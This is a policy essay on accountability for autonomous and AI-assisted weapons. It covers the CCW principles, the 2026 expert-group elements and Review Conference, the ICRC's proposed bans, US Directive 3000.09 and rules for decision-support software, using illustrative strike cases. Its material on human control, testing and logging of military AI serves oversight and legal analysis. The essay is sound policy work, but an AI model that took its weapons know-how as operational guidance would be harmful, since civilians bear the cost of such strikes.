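For more than a decade, governments have been discussing rules in Geneva for weapons that select their own targets, like the colonel's munition. These rules would not have covered the Minab strike, because people chose its target. One way to judge each rule is by what it would add to existing law for someone investigating the munition's strike on the bus, which killed nine passengers.

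### The principle of 2019

In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One says that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under this principle, a government whose munition hits a bus can't simply blame the software.

But hardly any government wanted to use that excuse, and the principle leaves the harder questions open. It doesn't identify which human is responsible, so the lieutenant, the colonel, the general and the engineer could all accept it while each believing it meant one of the others. It also sets no standard of care, so it treats the general who ignored reports of earlier bus strikes the same as the officer whose well-tested weapon killed a farmer.

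*Statement on Box V* (2026), a speech by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, supports the principle but argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons. This is persuasive for officers, who can hardly answer for an attack they could not influence, but less so for states, which can owe compensation even when no individual controlled the attack.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

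Between 2024 and 2026 a group of governmental experts, open to all the CCW's parties, spent 30 days of formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument", provisions that could go into a treaty or something weaker. The group adopted them by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them a week later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a speech-recognition transcript. The elements would require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law. They would also require that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances, and they include measures on responsibility and accountability.

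The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, sets out such measures in detail. It repeats the 2019 principle and adds that states "must ensure individual accountability", partly by keeping weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The group changed the text after this December draft, so the final wording may differ from the provisions in the table.

| Draft provision | Who would have to act | What it could add after the bus strike |
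|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks | Commanders and planners | An order without limits would be evidence of a fault |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without a person | Developers and buyers | Investigators could ask who accepted a weapon that was able to do so |
| Provide understandable displays and train users in the weapon's limitations | The army | The colonel could less easily claim ignorance about buses |
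| Ensure effective internal mechanisms to investigate and act on possible violations | The state | Somebody would have to examine the strike, though perhaps in secret |

The limits on each attack would probably do the most for accountability, because investigators could check for them in a written order. The colonel sent the munition over a whole district for two hours. If the rules had required a limit suited to the surroundings, such as one attack on one road within 20 minutes, investigators could tell from the order whether the colonel had set one, without reconstructing what the drone's camera recorded.

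The provision on investigations is weak. It calls for "internal" mechanisms but sets no deadline, and it doesn't require an investigator from outside the armed forces or a published result. The Pentagon could say that its unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike satisfied the provision.

The draft had also become somewhat weaker. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 version included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 version only describes such control as necessary and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it. It is harder to show that an officer has broken a recommendation than a ban.

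The biggest cuts to the text came at the end of the negotiations. A July 2026 draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports that the final text mentions none of the four, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final text also dropped references to design and development, which matters for the engineer in the bus example. Predictability and reliability help people foresee what a weapon will do, and traceability and explainability help provide a usable record of what it did. Generative AI weakens these conditions most, so the cuts removed the wording that would have been most useful against a weapon run by a language model.

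Some governments also read the remaining text narrowly. Shortly before the adoption, the Turkish delegate said that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL, according to the UN transcript of the session. The delegate added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Turkey makes the Kargu-2, the loitering munition reported in Libya. If other producers take the same view, a victim's government could not use the elements to demand the software for its own tests.

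### Two more years of talks

The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years and sat from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Human Rights Watch (2026), writing with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol before autonomous weapons became entrenched in military practice.

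About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates then argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November, InfoCom reports. Although Ukraine depends heavily on drones, it was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site.

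The compromise gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews. The result could be a binding protocol or a political declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Whether the rules took the form of a binding protocol or a declaration would matter to the passengers' families. If a binding protocol limited the duration and area of attacks, their government could claim that the attacking state had breached it, without having to prove what precautions were feasible that day. A protocol could also require its parties to make violations a crime under their own law, as the Ottawa Convention does for anti-personnel mines. A declaration would do neither, but it might still influence army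 manuals, and an inquiry could ask why officers had departed from their government's promise.

Many more states support a treaty than the outcome suggests. In October, 163 states, about 84% of the UN's 193 members, backed a non-binding resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Within the CCW, 70 of the 128 parties had backed negotiations by September, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to start them.

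States can avoid the consensus rule by negotiating in another forum. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the General Assembly adopted it within days by a majority vote. The Ottawa Convention was also negotiated outside the CCW. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that convention, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have withdrawn from it because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers would give courts in the participating countries a clear rule, but it probably would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

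### The ICRC's two bans

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts the rest. The July draft already prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ICRC wanted to keep that ban and add one on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It also proposed limiting the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships.

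The ICRC wants to protect people from autonomous weapons mainly because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such weapons against them would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. A surrendering soldier has the same shape and body heat as one about to shoot. The ICRC also warns that police forces might use these weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that criminals or armed groups might acquire them.

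The working paper justifies the "by nature" limit on the grounds that a civilian object can change status between launch and impact. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A weapon that may attack only tanks may never attack a bus, so an officer could not defend a strike on one by saying that soldiers had ridden in it that morning.

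These rules would help with accountability because the violation would come earlier and be easier to see. An army would break the rules by launching an autonomous weapon that targets people, whomever the weapon then killed. An investigator would have to prove which weapon the officer launched and with what target profile, but not what the officer knew about each victim. Nobody can say why the machine chose one person over another, but the investigator would not need to know, because leaving that choice to the machine would already be prohibited.

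However, the profile is software, so the same drone might carry a profile for tanks in the morning and one for people in the afternoon, and the wreckage could look identical. The ICRC's wording covers how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed, so a lieutenant who loaded the second profile would break the rule, but proving it would still require the log. The colonel's munition could also comply with both the ban on targeting people and the "by nature" limit, because an artillery lorry is a military object, and still mistake a bus for an artillery lorry.

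The ban on unpredictable weapons might cover that mistake, depending on how much error it allows. The draft sets no numerical limit, so lawyers could argue either way about whether 300 test flights without an error make a weapon's effects foreseeable over a town. A weapon controlled by a language model would be less likely to meet the standard than one controlled by a classifier, because language models are harder to test. This ban would restrict generative AI more directly than any of the ICRC's other proposals.

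### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that these weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm, and that human control is important but each state should decide what form it takes.

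An autonomous ship's gun can save the crew by reacting faster than they could, and a weapon that identifies tanks better than a frightened soldier does might spare civilians. The UN General Assembly recognised in a resolution on autonomous weapons from the previous year that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. The ICRC's limits would still allow the ship's gun. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people would lead to more deaths if a future weapon distinguished fighters from bystanders better than soldiers do, but nobody has shown that such a weapon exists.

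Letting each state decide what form human control takes is harder to reconcile with accountability. If a government can count one signature a month as control, outsiders cannot show that control was missing.

The United States also holds that existing law suffices. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, reported in March that some delegations, including the American one, still opposed concepts related to human control. The United States reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The difference matters in an inquiry because a log can show that an officer had no means of stopping a weapon, but it can seldom show that the officer acted in bad faith. Officers who make the honest mistakes that already escape criminal law would probably meet the American standard too.

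Supporters of new rules want to close what they see as gaps in existing law, which places duties on states and individuals, never on machines. The chair described this position to Reuters in March and called for urgent progress (Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). Austria said in September that without a common rule, states would apply a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

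Opponents of a new treaty are right that existing law already forbids an officer to aim a munition at civilians and holds the state responsible for what its army does. The law is much less clear about when an attack begins, or whether an honest mistake breaches the rule of distinction, and a treaty could settle such questions in advance. A treaty could also address the general who carelessly keeps using a faulty munition, whom the ICC would probably have to acquit. None of the proposed elements would address that case directly, because they don't change the definition of crimes.

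### The American directive

The most detailed rules now in force are national. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. In a 2018 paper, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even different functions of the same weapon. The judgment may concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so the colonel's decision to launch could satisfy the directive.

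The phrase alone would therefore be of little help to an inquiry, but the procedure around it could help more. Developers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve covered weapons before formal development, and three before the armed forces field them. After the bus strike, investigators would know whose signatures to look for, and the engineer and the lieutenant could point to officials far above them who had to approve the weapon.

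The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, is one of the officials who must approve development. He led the Pentagon's side in the dispute over Anthropic's limits. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", when mistakes may be most likely.

Congress has added some supervision without rewriting the directive, whose 2023 text was still in force in the spring of 2026. The Pentagon must report changes to the directive to Congress within 30 days and, until 2029, report each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence act for the 2026 financial year also requires it to notify Congress of any waiver. These duties help lawmakers find out about a weapon before it kills anyone, but they give victims no right to see the reviews, and a later defence secretary could relax the policy without a vote in Congress.

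The directive would apply to a weapon that used a language model to select and attack targets. It requires new tests whenever such a system changes, including through machine learning. If a supplier replaced its model every three months, the Pentagon would have to test the weapon four times a year or keep an old model. The tests would be a safeguard, but they would also give commanders a strong incentive to ask for waivers. The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to Maven's advice to a planner.

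### Rules for software that advises

The CCW elements also leave out software that only advises, whatever type of AI it uses. They would cover an agent that directs drones by itself, but not a model that summarises reports about Building 14 for the captain, because the captain approves the strike.

A treaty with that boundary could let an army avoid the limits on duration and area by keeping a person at a screen to press "approve" every few seconds. If pressing the button counts as intervention, the system is no longer an autonomous weapon, even though nobody has much more control than before. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias, which would help, but the request covered only autonomous weapons, and the bias matters most in approvals made with decision-support systems.

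The proposals that do cover such software are voluntary so far. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers decision-support systems. Governments that endorse it agree to train users in a system's limitations and to let their own defence personnel audit its methods and data. Such audits could help an army find out why the captain's panel hid the sentence about families, but the declaration gives the families themselves nothing.

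The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, the Dutch-backed body for which Boulanin wrote his note, went further in its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*. The report covers military AI as a whole and recommends that states build legal and ethical requirements into a system from its design to its retirement. Under this approach, a state would require that the panel show warnings in full before anyone bought it, and would name someone to check this after each update. The investigators of Building 14 would then have had a person to question about the missing field. The commission can only advise, so the approach depends on governments choosing to follow it.

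Assaad and Dorsey's demand that officers keep the authority to question a recommendation could also become a rule. To be useful in court, the rule would have to require things that leave a record, such as access to the original footage, a minimum time for each review and regular tests with planted mistakes. If an army caught only 30% of the planted mistakes and carried on as before, the test results would be evidence of carelessness. The rule would also need logging requirements, or nobody could show that officers had ignored it.

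Critics object that no state could verify whether another obeyed rules like these. Inspectors can count missiles and test a factory for nerve agents, but the same computer can run a map with or without a language model, and no army will show its rivals how long it spends on each target. The Biological Weapons Convention gives this worry some support, since it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a party to it.

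This is a powerful objection to a treaty meant to stop rivals from gaining an advantage, but it is less damaging if the aim is to make an army answer for a strike that has already happened. IHL has many rules that nobody can verify in advance, including the rule against disproportionate attacks, and courts apply them afterwards to whatever evidence survives. Unlike a foreign inspector, a parliament can also order audits of its own army, give the auditors security clearance and refuse to pay for software that fails.

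Minab suggests that such a law would need to do more than add another duty to check. American officers were already supposed to compare old target data with newer imagery, and apparently nobody did so for the school. A parliament could require the targeting software to withhold coordinates until someone had entered the date of the latest image and signed to confirm the comparison. An officer could still sign without looking, but an investigator would then have a record of who made the false statement and when, and military courts already deal with false statements.
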